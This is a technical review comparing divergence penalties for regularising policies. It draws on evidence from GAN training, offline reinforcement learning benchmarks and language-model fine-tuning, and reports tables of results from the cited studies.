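Heavier tails weaken the bound on W. Bobkov and Duggal cite a result by Bolley and Villani that if only the average of exp(c · distance) is finite, W is at most a constant times (√KL + KL). If the average squared distance is finite but no such exponential average is, KL does not bound W, but Bobkov and Duggal's results imply that W is at most a constant times the square root of chi-squared.

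When distances have very heavy tails, limiting Wasserstein distance directly can prevent changes that barely affect the other measures. Suppose a trading agent outputs a trade size, the distance between two trades is their difference in size, and the reference makes trades larger than x with probability x^−2. The policy with a threshold of 10^6 in the earlier table has a KL of 0.00015 nats and a total variation of 0.00001, but its Wasserstein distance from the reference is about 20, ten times the reference's average trade size.

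## Evidence from generative adversarial networks

Support mismatch is most extreme in training generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns to generate new data, usually images, that resemble real examples, but at first its outputs look nothing like them. GAN researchers have therefore compared many of the same divergences, though their goal is to bring two distributions together rather than to keep them from drifting apart.

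### How a GAN trains

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. Training alternates between them. The discriminator learns to raise log D on real images and log(1 − D) on generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real.

The real data serve as the reference here. If t is the generator's probability of an image divided by the data's probability of it, the best discriminator outputs D = 1/(1 + t). With that discriminator, each choice of loss corresponds to a divergence.

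| Loss | What the generator minimises | Corresponding divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | average of log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon |
| Non-saturating | average of −log D | reverse KL minus twice Jensen–Shannon |
| Least squares | average of (D − 1)² | a bounded relative of chi-squared, for certain settings |
| Wasserstein | average of −D, with a limit on D's slope | Wasserstein distance |

In the last two rows, D is a score that can take any value, not a probability.

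Arjovsky and Bottou derived the second row in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). They regard the minus sign as an apparent fault because it pushes the two distributions apart. But the combined marginal penalty, log(1 + t) plus a constant, always rises with t and grows like reverse KL's when t is large. The minimax loss's marginal penalty, log(t/(1 + t)), levels off as t grows.

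### Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, while a typical generator starts from about a hundred random numbers. The images it can produce therefore form a thin surface of about a hundred dimensions inside the space of all possible images. Real images probably lie close to a thin surface too. Two such surfaces may cross, as two curves on a sheet of paper do, but the crossing has zero probability under both distributions.

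Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists. It outputs 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, and it is flat around almost every image of either kind. The generator learns from how D changes as its images change, so a flat discriminator gives it nothing to learn from. If a discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both value and slope, the gradient of the minimax loss is less than

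M · ε/(1 − ε)

where M limits how fast the images change with the generator's parameters. A better discriminator thus means a weaker training signal.

To measure this effect, they trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked very good. Over 4,000 discriminator steps, the gradient of the minimax loss shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

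The non-saturating loss is meant to keep the generator's gradient from vanishing when the discriminator confidently rejects its images. Most discriminators compute a score and convert it into a probability D that the image is real. The minimax gradient is the slope of the score multiplied by D, while the non-saturating gradient is the same slope multiplied by 1 − D. For a generated image with D = 0.00001, the first factor is 0.00001 and the second is almost 1.

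Arjovsky and Bottou found a different problem with the non-saturating loss. As the discriminator improved, the gradients grew larger and noisier unless the generator had already converged, and updates based on them made the images noticeably worse. They attribute this to the gradient dividing the slope of D by D itself. Near a perfect discriminator both are almost zero, so the gradient becomes a ratio of two small errors. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, this ratio has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

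One proposed remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images. The noise spreads each distribution over the whole space, so the supports overlap, much as a softmax gives every response a nonzero probability.

### The parallel-lines example

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) shows the same problem with two lines. The data points are spread evenly along the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the generator's points are spread evenly along the line from (θ, 0) to (θ, 1). Training only has to bring θ to zero.

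| Gap between the lines, θ | KL, either direction | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When θ is not zero, the lines share no points, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the total variation distance is 1. On its own line, each distribution has twice the density of the average of the two distributions, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The Wasserstein distance is θ, because the shortest way to turn one distribution into the other is to move every point straight across. Of these measures, only the Wasserstein distance changes as the lines approach each other, so it is the only one that gives gradient descent a direction.

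A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that approximates the function h in the dual form of Wasserstein distance. For the parallel lines, the best h is the horizontal position, which has the same slope everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) attributes many of the method's failures to clipping and replaces it with a gradient penalty, which penalises the critic when its slope differs from 1.

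The first results seemed to support the theory. Arjovsky and colleagues trained ordinary and Wasserstein GANs on photographs of bedrooms, using three generator designs. With the standard design, both produced good images. Without batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the signals inside a network, the ordinary GAN failed to learn. With a simple fully connected generator, it suffered from mode collapse, producing many near-copies of a few images. The Wasserstein GAN produced usable images with all three designs. Its critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance also fell as the images improved, while the ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near log 2 whether or not the images improved.

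### Does Wasserstein distance explain the improvement?

*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) tested the parallel-lines example experimentally. A non-saturating GAN learned to move its line onto the data, although minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence by gradient descent would have failed. The theory assumes that the discriminator is nearly perfect at every step, but in practice it isn't. When the discriminator's output is small but not flat, the non-saturating loss still gives the generator a strong gradient.

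The theory was partly right, however. In repeated trials, 100 discriminator updates for every generator update gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. The non-saturating GAN was also the most sensitive to its settings and fitted the data less well than the other methods when the line lay in a higher-dimensional space.

Fedus and colleagues then added gradient penalties to the non-saturating GAN, although the theory of Wasserstein distance does not justify them there. The penalties made training more reliable on artificial data and images. On three image datasets, with 27 settings for each method, the penalised non-saturating GANs performed similarly to the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and trained much faster. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the discriminator smooth, whichever divergence the loss represents.

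*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017), the largest of these comparisons, tested seven GAN losses with nearly the same network design. It tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each of four datasets, then retrained the best combination 50 times. It measured results by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. The table gives the average FID for five of the losses, where lower is better.

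| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The minimax loss did worse than the non-saturating loss on every dataset, which fits the vanishing-gradient explanation. Generators trained with the minimax loss still learned, presumably because the discriminator never became perfect.

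Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the non-saturating one, although their averages slightly favor Wasserstein GANs. The version with clipping has a lower FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST, and the version with a gradient penalty has a much lower FID on faces. But they warn against ranking methods by their best scores, because a weaker method with a large search budget can beat a stronger one with a small budget. The Wasserstein GAN with clipping was also more sensitive than the non-saturating GAN when they reused settings from one dataset on another.

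*StudioGAN* (2022), a later, broader benchmark, covers four adversarial losses and seven network architectures. The findings it highlights are about architectures. For example, StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

### When a better estimate gives worse images

The most direct challenge is *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), in which Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues computed the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 41.21. They then trained a critic with a gradient penalty on the same images for 300,000 steps, far more than it would get between generator updates in normal training. Even after they corrected for the critic's slope, its estimate was only about a tenth of the true distance. In a two-dimensional problem, where estimation should be easy,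 the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

The c-transform, another way of computing the dual form, closely estimated the true distance between each batch of real faces and each batch of generated ones. But it produced blurry faces, while the inaccurate gradient-penalty method produced realistic ones.

Part of the reason is that distances between small batches are misleading. Two random points from a standard 20-dimensional Gaussian are typically about 6.2 apart, but each is only about 4.4 from the centre. Pairing up the points in two batches doesn't close this gap unless the batches are huge, so a generator that always outputs the centre can score better than one that reproduces the distribution perfectly. Similarly, Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch repeating the average face was closer to random batches of real faces than another batch of real faces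 was. They extrapolate that reducing the error in the estimated distance to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take more than 10^20 samples.

They also tried Sinkhorn versions of the distance, which need far fewer samples, but the faces stayed blurry. They therefore blame the pixel-by-pixel distance between individual images. A photograph and a slightly altered copy can be farther apart on this measure than two photographs of different things. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, since they left a test with a better image distance to future work. FID gives it some support, because it is a kind of Wasserstein distance computed between features instead of pixels, and it agrees reasonably well with human judgements of quality.

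### Least squares and chi-squared

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, train the discriminator to output one number for real images and another for generated ones, and they penalise the squared error. They prove that with suitable target numbers the generator minimises a chi-squared divergence. However, this divergence compares the sum of the two distributions with twice the generator's distribution. Written as an f-divergence, it has

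f(t) = (t − 1)²/(t + 1)

Because of its denominator, this divergence never exceeds 2. It equals 2 whenever the supports are disjoint, so for the parallel lines it is as flat as Jensen–Shannon. In the worked example, it is about 0.01 whether q is 10^−6 or 10^−100, while the chi-squared divergence used in fine-tuning is 100 in the first case and 10^96 in the second.

Mao and colleagues also trained their models with target values that don't meet the theorem's conditions, because performance had been similar either way. They reported better images and more stable training than with ordinary GANs. In the larger comparison, the least-squares loss was the least reliable, with a standard deviation of 47.5 on CIFAR-10. Neither result is evidence for or against a chi-squared penalty such as χPO's.

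### What applies to fine-tuning

A GAN needs a gradient at the start of training, when the generator's images are far from the data. Fine-tuning instead starts with the policy equal to the reference, so t = 1 for every output and the penalty is at its minimum. Vanishing gradients therefore do no harm at first, but they could matter later if the reward has moved the policy away from the reference and the penalty has to bring it back.

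Even then, a flat divergence harms a language model less than a GAN. A GAN's generator improves by adjusting the pixels of its images, so it needs a gradient that points towards the data. A language model's responses can't be adjusted slightly, so training changes token probabilities instead. The penalty's effect then depends on how much the marginal penalty differs between outputs. Under Jensen–Shannon this difference is small, however rare B is, but it is not zero, so training still moves probability out of B.

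A softmax policy can also make the gradient vanish. When the policy produces B with probability α, the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of B is α(1 − α) times the difference in marginal penalty. If α = 1 − 10^−6 and q = 10^−6, the difference under reverse KL is 27.6β, but the gradient is only 0.000028β. The reward's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy is unchanged, but a collapsed policy would recover very slowly.

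Robot controllers are more like generators, since their actions can change by small amounts and some algorithms pass gradients through the action. If a narrow policy and a narrow reference barely overlap, a Jensen–Shannon penalty is nearly flat, as it is for the parallel lines. With reverse KL to a Gaussian reference, the gradients explode instead. Wasserstein distance has neither problem, so the original argument for Wasserstein GANs applies best to robot controllers.

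The argument is weaker for text because two different responses, unlike the parallel lines, cannot be arbitrarily close together. Arjovsky and colleagues note that on a finite set of outputs, Wasserstein distance approaches zero only when Jensen–Shannon divergence does. A Wasserstein penalty can still be small for swaps between near-synonyms if the distance between words is well chosen. The blurry faces show that this choice matters, because computing the Wasserstein distance more accurately did not help when the underlying distance was poor.

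Fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem of estimating distances from small batches, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token-level Wasserstein penalty can use these probabilities directly, whereas GAN training has only samples from the two distributions.

Methods that estimate t with a discriminator, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on states, do share the GAN's difficulty. In the worked example, a discriminator trained on 10,000 outputs from each policy will almost certainly see members of B only from the trained policy, whether q is 10^−6 or 10^−100. The data can't distinguish the two cases, so the discriminator's estimate of t depends on how long it trains and how smooth it has to be. A chi-squared penalty is especially vulnerable to this problem because its size depends heavily on the largest ratios.

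The GAN comparisons also show that a new divergence can easily get credit for improvements that have other causes. Researchers introduced gradient penalties with Wasserstein GANs, but the penalties helped other GANs too, and the apparent advantage of a loss depended on how thoroughly researchers had tuned the alternatives. The same problem affects comparisons of fine-tuning penalties, such as the earlier one between χPO and DPO at the same β.

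## Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning gives a more direct test than GANs, because researchers have trained the same policies with several of these divergences as the penalty. The learner has only a fixed dataset, and the reference is the behaviour policy that produced it.

### Why value estimates go wrong

Most offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Each record in the dataset contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The training program moves Q(s, a) towards the target

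r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The policy, in turn, learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

If the dataset has no example of a′ in s′, the network has to extrapolate Q(s′, a′), and the policy favours actions whose values it overestimates. The update copies the error into Q(s, a), and later updates copy it into the values of states that lead to s. An agent that could act would try a′, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't collect that data.

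Small errors can grow large in this way. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99, so the true value is zero. If the network's estimate for an action absent from the data is always 1 point above its estimate for the recorded action, the recorded action's estimate converges to 99. If the absent action's estimate is always 2% higher instead, any positive starting estimate grows without limit, because 0.99 × 1.02 is more than 1.

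Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) observed this in a simulated running robot in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. When they trained a standard algorithm on an expert's data, the robot earned negative returns while its value estimates were large and positive. Larger datasets did not help. Standard training often did well on data from a random policy, which covers every action, but failed on data from a near-optimal policy, which covers few. This is good evidence that actions missing from the data cause the problem, since random data is worse in most other ways.

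### Same support, different probabilities

Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, aims to restrict the policy to actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability at least some threshold ε. The policy may take those actions in any proportion. This is a support constraint, whereas a limit on KL or total variation is a distribution constraint.

The argument for a support constraint is clearest when the behaviour policy is nearly uniform. Suppose the behaviour policy picks evenly among 100 actions, and the best one can be identified from the data. Always taking that action satisfies the support constraint but has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the behaviour policy. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the learned policy could take the best action only about 8% of the time.

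They also prove a bound on the learned policy's long-run shortfall in value:

shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · G · δ + L/(1 − γ)

Here δ measures the error in a single value update on the allowed actions. G measures how much more often the allowed policies can visit a state than it appears in the data, and it is 1 if the only allowed policy is the behaviour policy. L is the largest loss in value that the restriction can cause in one step. Allowing more actions lowers L but raises G, and ε controls this trade-off.

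The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to predict performance. With γ = 0.99, the two multipliers are 9,900 and 100, and the proof in the appendix doubles the first. Kumar and colleagues' limit on G also depends on how often the data include the rarest state that the allowed actions can reach. If that state makes up a millionth of the data, the limit is about 10^8 times G's value for the behaviour policy.

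A support constraint also treats an action with ten records the same as one with ten thousand, if both pass the threshold. Kumar and colleagues expect a flexible network to be about equally accurate on both. That is reasonable if outcomes are predictable, but ten records give a poor estimate when rewards are noisy. A chi-squared penalty accounts for this difference because it grows with the probability ratio.

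### Maximum mean discrepancy

To approximate the support constraint, BEAR limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples from the two policies. It uses a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are actions from the trained policy, and y and y′ are actions from the behaviour policy, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

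MMD is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the worked example, the policy gives B a share α and the reference gives it q, so MMD equals (α − q) times the MMD between B and the other outputs. With a kernel between 0 and 1, this is at most 0.014 whether q is 10^−6, 10^−100 or zero. Like total variation, MMD therefore barely distinguishes an output that is rare under the reference from one that is absent.

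Exact MMD is zero only when the probabilities match, so it constrains more than support. Kumar and colleagues therefore rely on a crude estimate of it to constrain support. In their simulations with ten or fewer samples, a Gaussian could appear slightly closer to a uniform distribution over its range than to itself. An estimate this rough hardly penalises a policy for changing the probabilities within the range. In their experiments, four samples worked slightly better than ten, which fits this explanation.

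Replacing MMD with KL sped up learning on one task, but on two others the value estimates often diverged, and KL did worse than MMD even after extensive tuning.

### Four penalties compared after tuning

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion. They built a common framework, BRAC, that let them change one part of the algorithm at a time. They tested it on four robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

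For each robot, they trained a policy partway and recorded five datasets of a million steps each. One dataset came from that policy alone. The other four mixed in either random actions or Gaussian noise, each at two levels, and a fifth of the data in each of these four came from a policy that acted entirely at random.

They compared four penalties:

- MMD, using samples from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate the data.
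- KL, using the cloned policy's probabilities.
- KL, using a discriminator instead of a cloned policy.
- Wasserstein distance, using a critic like the one in a Wasserstein GAN.

For each penalty and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, then kept the combination with the best average performance. The table shows each chosen combination's average score over the five datasets. In the first four rows, the program subtracts the penalty from the value targets as well as from the policy's objective, which usually worked slightly better.

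| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, cloned policy | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, discriminator | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
| Wasserstein | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| No penalty | −918 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| Imitation only | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
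| Partly trained policy | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |

No divergence wins on every robot. The gap between the best and worst of the four ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 25% on Hopper, and all four far outperform the partly trained policy. On every robot, the four penalties differ less from one another than the MMD version differs from BEAR, which uses the same divergence with a more complicated algorithm. (BEAR's Hopper average includes a zero for one dataset, where its value estimates diverged.)

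BEAR adjusts its penalty weight during training, raising it whenever MMD is above a limit. Wu and colleagues found that, with the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect using a large penalty, so its good results are little evidence that enforcing a support constraint helps. A fixed weight did modestly but consistently better.

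Wu and colleagues also briefly tried versions of KL and Wasserstein distance designed to match only the support, but saw no clear benefit. They suggest that noise in these tasks produces more variety in the states a robot visits than in the actions recorded for any one state. If so, support and distribution constraints would behave similarly on these tasks but might differ on others.

Tuning may explain some of the disagreement with BEAR's results. Wu and colleagues found that KL looked worse than MMD when it used MMD's best settings, but the difference disappeared once they tuned KL separately. However, Kumar and colleagues had also tuned KL, so other differences between the algorithms probably matter too.

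Wu and colleagues chose settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a real offline learner cannot do. The learned values did not reliably predict which settings worked. Their comparison therefore shows that several divergences can work well with good settings, but not which is safest when nobody can check the settings. The two penalties that need a discriminator or critic were more sensitive to the choice of settings.

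The penalties also measure distance to a cloned policy, not to the true behaviour policy. With continuous states, a dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so it usually shows only one action per state. Cloning has to estimate the other possible actions from similar states, and the clone's variance can collapse in states far from the data, as in the door-opening experiment described earlier. A KL penalty may therefore perform poorly because the clone is inaccurate.

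The tested policy also differed from the penalised one, because at each step the program sampled ten actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. This can move the policy up to 1.4 nats further in KL, by the earlier formula for best-of-N sampling.

### Data from several policies

MMD can fail when the data contain several distinct behaviours. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, and never steer to 0, which would hit the obstacle. The table compares two policies that each take only one action.

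| Distance from the behaviour policy | Always 0 (absent) | Always +1 (half the data) |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.69 |

With this kernel, MMD is lower for the policy that hits the obstacle because its action, 0, is fairly similar to both recorded actions. Wasserstein distance is the same for the two policies, while total variation and reverse KL are lower for the policy that takes a recorded action.

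*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) uses a similar example to argue for KL. It reports that MMD with a Laplacian kernel is lowest when the policy is centred between two groups of recorded actions. This seems wrong, because an exact calculation puts the minimum near one of the groups. In the steering example, a Laplacian kernel of width 2 gives an MMD of 0.69 for the absent action and 0.56 for the recorded one, so MMD's failure depends on the kernel.

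Their experiments are more convincing. They compared KL and MMD within their own algorithm on six datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. KL and MMD performed similarly on two datasets, and KL did slightly better on two others. On the last two, which combined data from a mediocre policy and an expert, KL did far better, and MMD failed to beat simple imitation.

Across the six benchmark datasets that the BRAC+ paper classes as having several modes, BRAC+ averaged 76.3, compared with 46.9 for BEAR and about 28 for two versions of the original BRAC. Across the six it classes as having one mode, BRAC+ averaged 34.9 and BEAR 32.8. These averages are weaker evidence about the choice of divergence, because BRAC+ includes other changes and sets its KL limit separately for different datasets. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

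One of those changes addresses a problem that KL does not solve. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, estimated values can keep rising even when the policy's KL from the behaviour policy is small. Suppose that, in the self-looping state, the policy takes a very rare action 1% of the time, as in the worked example's main case, where the KL is only 0.082 nats. If the network's value estimate for that action is slightly more than twice its estimate for the common one, the common action's value grows without limit.

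BRAC+ penalises steep slopes in the value function at the policy's actions. Without this penalty, the value estimates diverged on three of the six datasets. The penalty usually improved performance, although in one case it seems to have suppressed correct estimates for actions absent from the data. As with GANs, a smoother network helped regardless of the choice of divergence.

### Staying on the support by construction

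*ReFORM* replaces the penalty with a design that can produce only supported actions. A finite limit on KL divergence also rules out unsupported actions, but the paper proves that a limit on Wasserstein distance does not unless it is zero, because a policy can move a little probability just outside the support.

The method uses two networks. The first learns to imitate the dataset by turning noise drawn uniformly from a ball into actions. The second learns to choose the noise that leads to the most valuable actions. Whenever a step would take the noise outside the ball, the program removes the outward part of the movement. Every resulting action is therefore one that the imitation network could have produced, and the method has no penalty weight to tune.

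Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM on 40 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and object handling. Half used clean data from an expert, and half used noisy data from a much worse policy. They compared ReFORM with a Wasserstein penalty at three strengths, and with DSRL, which also chooses noise for an imitation model. The table shows each method's average scores, which run from 0 for the worst return on a task to 100 for the best.

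| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, tenth of the tuned strength | 26 | 70 |
| Wasserstein, tuned strength | 66 | 33 |
| Wasserstein, ten times the tuned strength | 35 | 7 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |

ReFORM used the same settings throughout. DSRL's settings and the tuned strength for the Wasserstein penalty came from earlier work on the clean data. The noisy data needed a penalty about ten times weaker. With the better strength for each kind of data, the Wasserstein penalty scored 66 and 70. Much of ReFORM's advantage on noisy data therefore came from having no penalty strength to choose.

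On 12 tasks from D4RL, the tuned Wasserstein penalty averaged 72 and ReFORM averaged 71, so a penalty that does not guarantee that the policy stays within the data's support can work about as well. Zhang and colleagues did not compare ReFORM with any method that used a KL penalty, so their experiments don't show whether KL would have been too restrictive.

ReFORM also guarantees support only relative to the imitation network, so it can choose actions that the behaviour policy never took if that network produces them. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods with support constraints generally need a pre-trained model of the behaviour policy, either to estimate probabilities or to generate actions.

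### An entropy bonus that acts as a KL penalty

The same group found in *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) that a support constraint alone was not enough. They trained agents to reach a target without hitting obstacles. When they constrained only the support, the policy settled on almost a single action, whose estimated value was falsely high, and the agents got stuck at a wall. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, fixed both the policy and the value estimates.

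LASER adds this entropy bonus to the policy that chooses the noise. In its main design, the bonus is closely related to keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, although Zhang and colleagues present the two as separate. The entropy of the noise is a constant minus its KL from uniform noise, and the imitation network turns uniform noise into imitated behaviour. If the network is invertible, as an exact version of theirs would be, mapping noise to actions leaves the KL unchanged. The bonus is then a reverse KL penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour policy.

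With one set of hyperparameters, LASER came within 5% of the best method's success rate in 34 of 40 settings. The results changed little when the weight on the entropy bonus varied between 0.05 and 0.2. This suggests that a moderate KL penalty can improve a policy that is already on the support.

However, this is not strong evidence for one divergence over another. QAM, another method in the comparison, has the same target, the behaviour policy reweighted by the exponential of the value, but did worse overall. The two methods differ mainly in how they train towards it. Zhang and colleagues also gave the imitation network noise with a different density on the same ball, while still rewarding the policy for staying close to uniform noise. Final success rates were similar on the one task they tested, so the exact reference probabilities may not have mattered much there.

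### Between a support constraint and KL

Support constraints and KL penalties can also be two settings of the same method. The reverse KL is the policy's average log-probability for its own actions minus the reference's average log-probability for them. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, give these two parts separate weights, β and λ, so that the best policy is proportional to

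ref(a)^(λ/β) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

When λ = β, this is the usual optimum for a KL penalty. When λ = 0, the reference probabilities have no effect, except that a separate rule excludes unsupported actions. A large λ makes the policy imitate the most common actions. If one action is a million times rarer than another under the reference, this lowers its relative probability under the policy by a factor of a million at λ = β, a thousand at λ = β/2, and not at all at λ = 0.

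Han and colleagues adjust λ during training, raising it when the policy's actions become too improbable under the behaviour policy and lowering it when the actions are more probable than necessary. They report the best overall results on D4RL and a newer benchmark, NeoRL2. The method still needs a threshold for how improbable the actions may become.

*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) similarly relaxes a KL constraint towards a support constraint when fine-tuning a language model on a fixed dataset. It uses a separate network to estimate the support. None of the comparisons described here includes a chi-squared penalty, although Huang and colleagues cite several studies that use one for robots and similar agents.

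Han and colleagues' formula also shows a practical advantage of KL. They train the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(advantage/β) · ref(a)^((λ − β)/β)

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average. At λ = β, the reference probability drops out of the weight, because common actions already appear more often in the dataset. At λ = 0, the program has to divide by the reference probability, which it can only estimate with a cloned policy. If the clone makes a rare action look ten times rarer than it is, that action gets ten times too much weight.

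## Evidence from language-model fine-tuning

Na and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model with seven penalties, including the chi-squared penalty, which the offline comparisons lacked. They were mainly interested in a Wasserstein penalty, which is smaller for a shift from "cat" to "kitten" than for a shift from "cat" to "table".

### A Wasserstein penalty for each token

Na and colleagues define the distance d between two tokens as the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the learned vectors that represent them in the reference model. At each position in a response, they compare the policy's next-token distribution with the reference's.

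They use the Sinkhorn distance, which gives the best transport plan a simple form. The plan moves u(x) · K(x, y) · v(y) of the probability between tokens x and y, where K(x, y) = exp(−λ · d(x, y)), u and v are positive multipliers, and λ sets how strongly the plan favours short moves. The program starts with every multiplier at 1 and alternates two updates:

u(x) = policy(x) / Σ K(x, y) · v(y), summed over y

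v(y) = ref(y) / Σ K(x, y) · u(x), summed over x

The first update makes the plan's totals match the policy, and the second makes them match the reference. After several rounds, the program subtracts β · log u(x)/λ from the reward for the sampled token x. This charge is the marginal penalty for x. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which contradicts its own derivation. The charges rose with the KL penalty during training, with a correlation of 0.917, so the program probably used the right sign.)

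Because a full table of K would be too large to store, Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, they also keep only the 128 most probable tokens under each model, plus the sampled token, and merge the rest into one category. With these shortcuts, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours, 2.5% longer than with KL. Peak memory use rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

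The shortcuts may bring back some of KL's behaviour under support mismatch. If the policy uses a token far more often than the reference does, and neither the token's neighbours nor the merged category can supply the missing probability, no valid plan exists and each further round multiplies the token's u by the ratio t. With the settings for summaries (ten rounds, λ = 100) and the chosen β, the resulting penalty is about 0.0045 · log t, compared with 0.005 · log t for the reverse KL penalty in the same experiment.

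Many tokens could be isolated in this way. The ten most likely next tokens were about 3.7 apart on average. Unless the program rescaled the distances, this gives exp(−370), which rounds to zero in single precision. But the method does not behave exactly like a rescaled KL penalty. Doubling λ and halving the number of rounds would each weaken such a penalty by a similar amount, yet doubling λ left the win rate against reverse KL at 61%, while halving the rounds cut it to 33%.

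### Seven penalties compared

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to hold helpful conversations (HH-RLHF). For each penalty they tried eight values of β and reported the best model. To compare two models, they drew 50 prompts and asked GPT-4 which model had responded better, and they repeated this five times. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each penalty's model won against the reference model and against the model trained with reverse KL. The alpha divergence is the f-divergence with f(t) = 2(√t − 1)².

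| Penalty | TL;DR, against reference | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH-RLHF, against reference | HH-RLHF, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Alpha | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
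| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

With 250 comparisons, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. Wasserstein's lead over reverse KL exceeds this margin on both datasets, but its lead over chi-squared on TL;DR falls within it. However, chi-squared did worst of all the methods against reverse KL in conversations.

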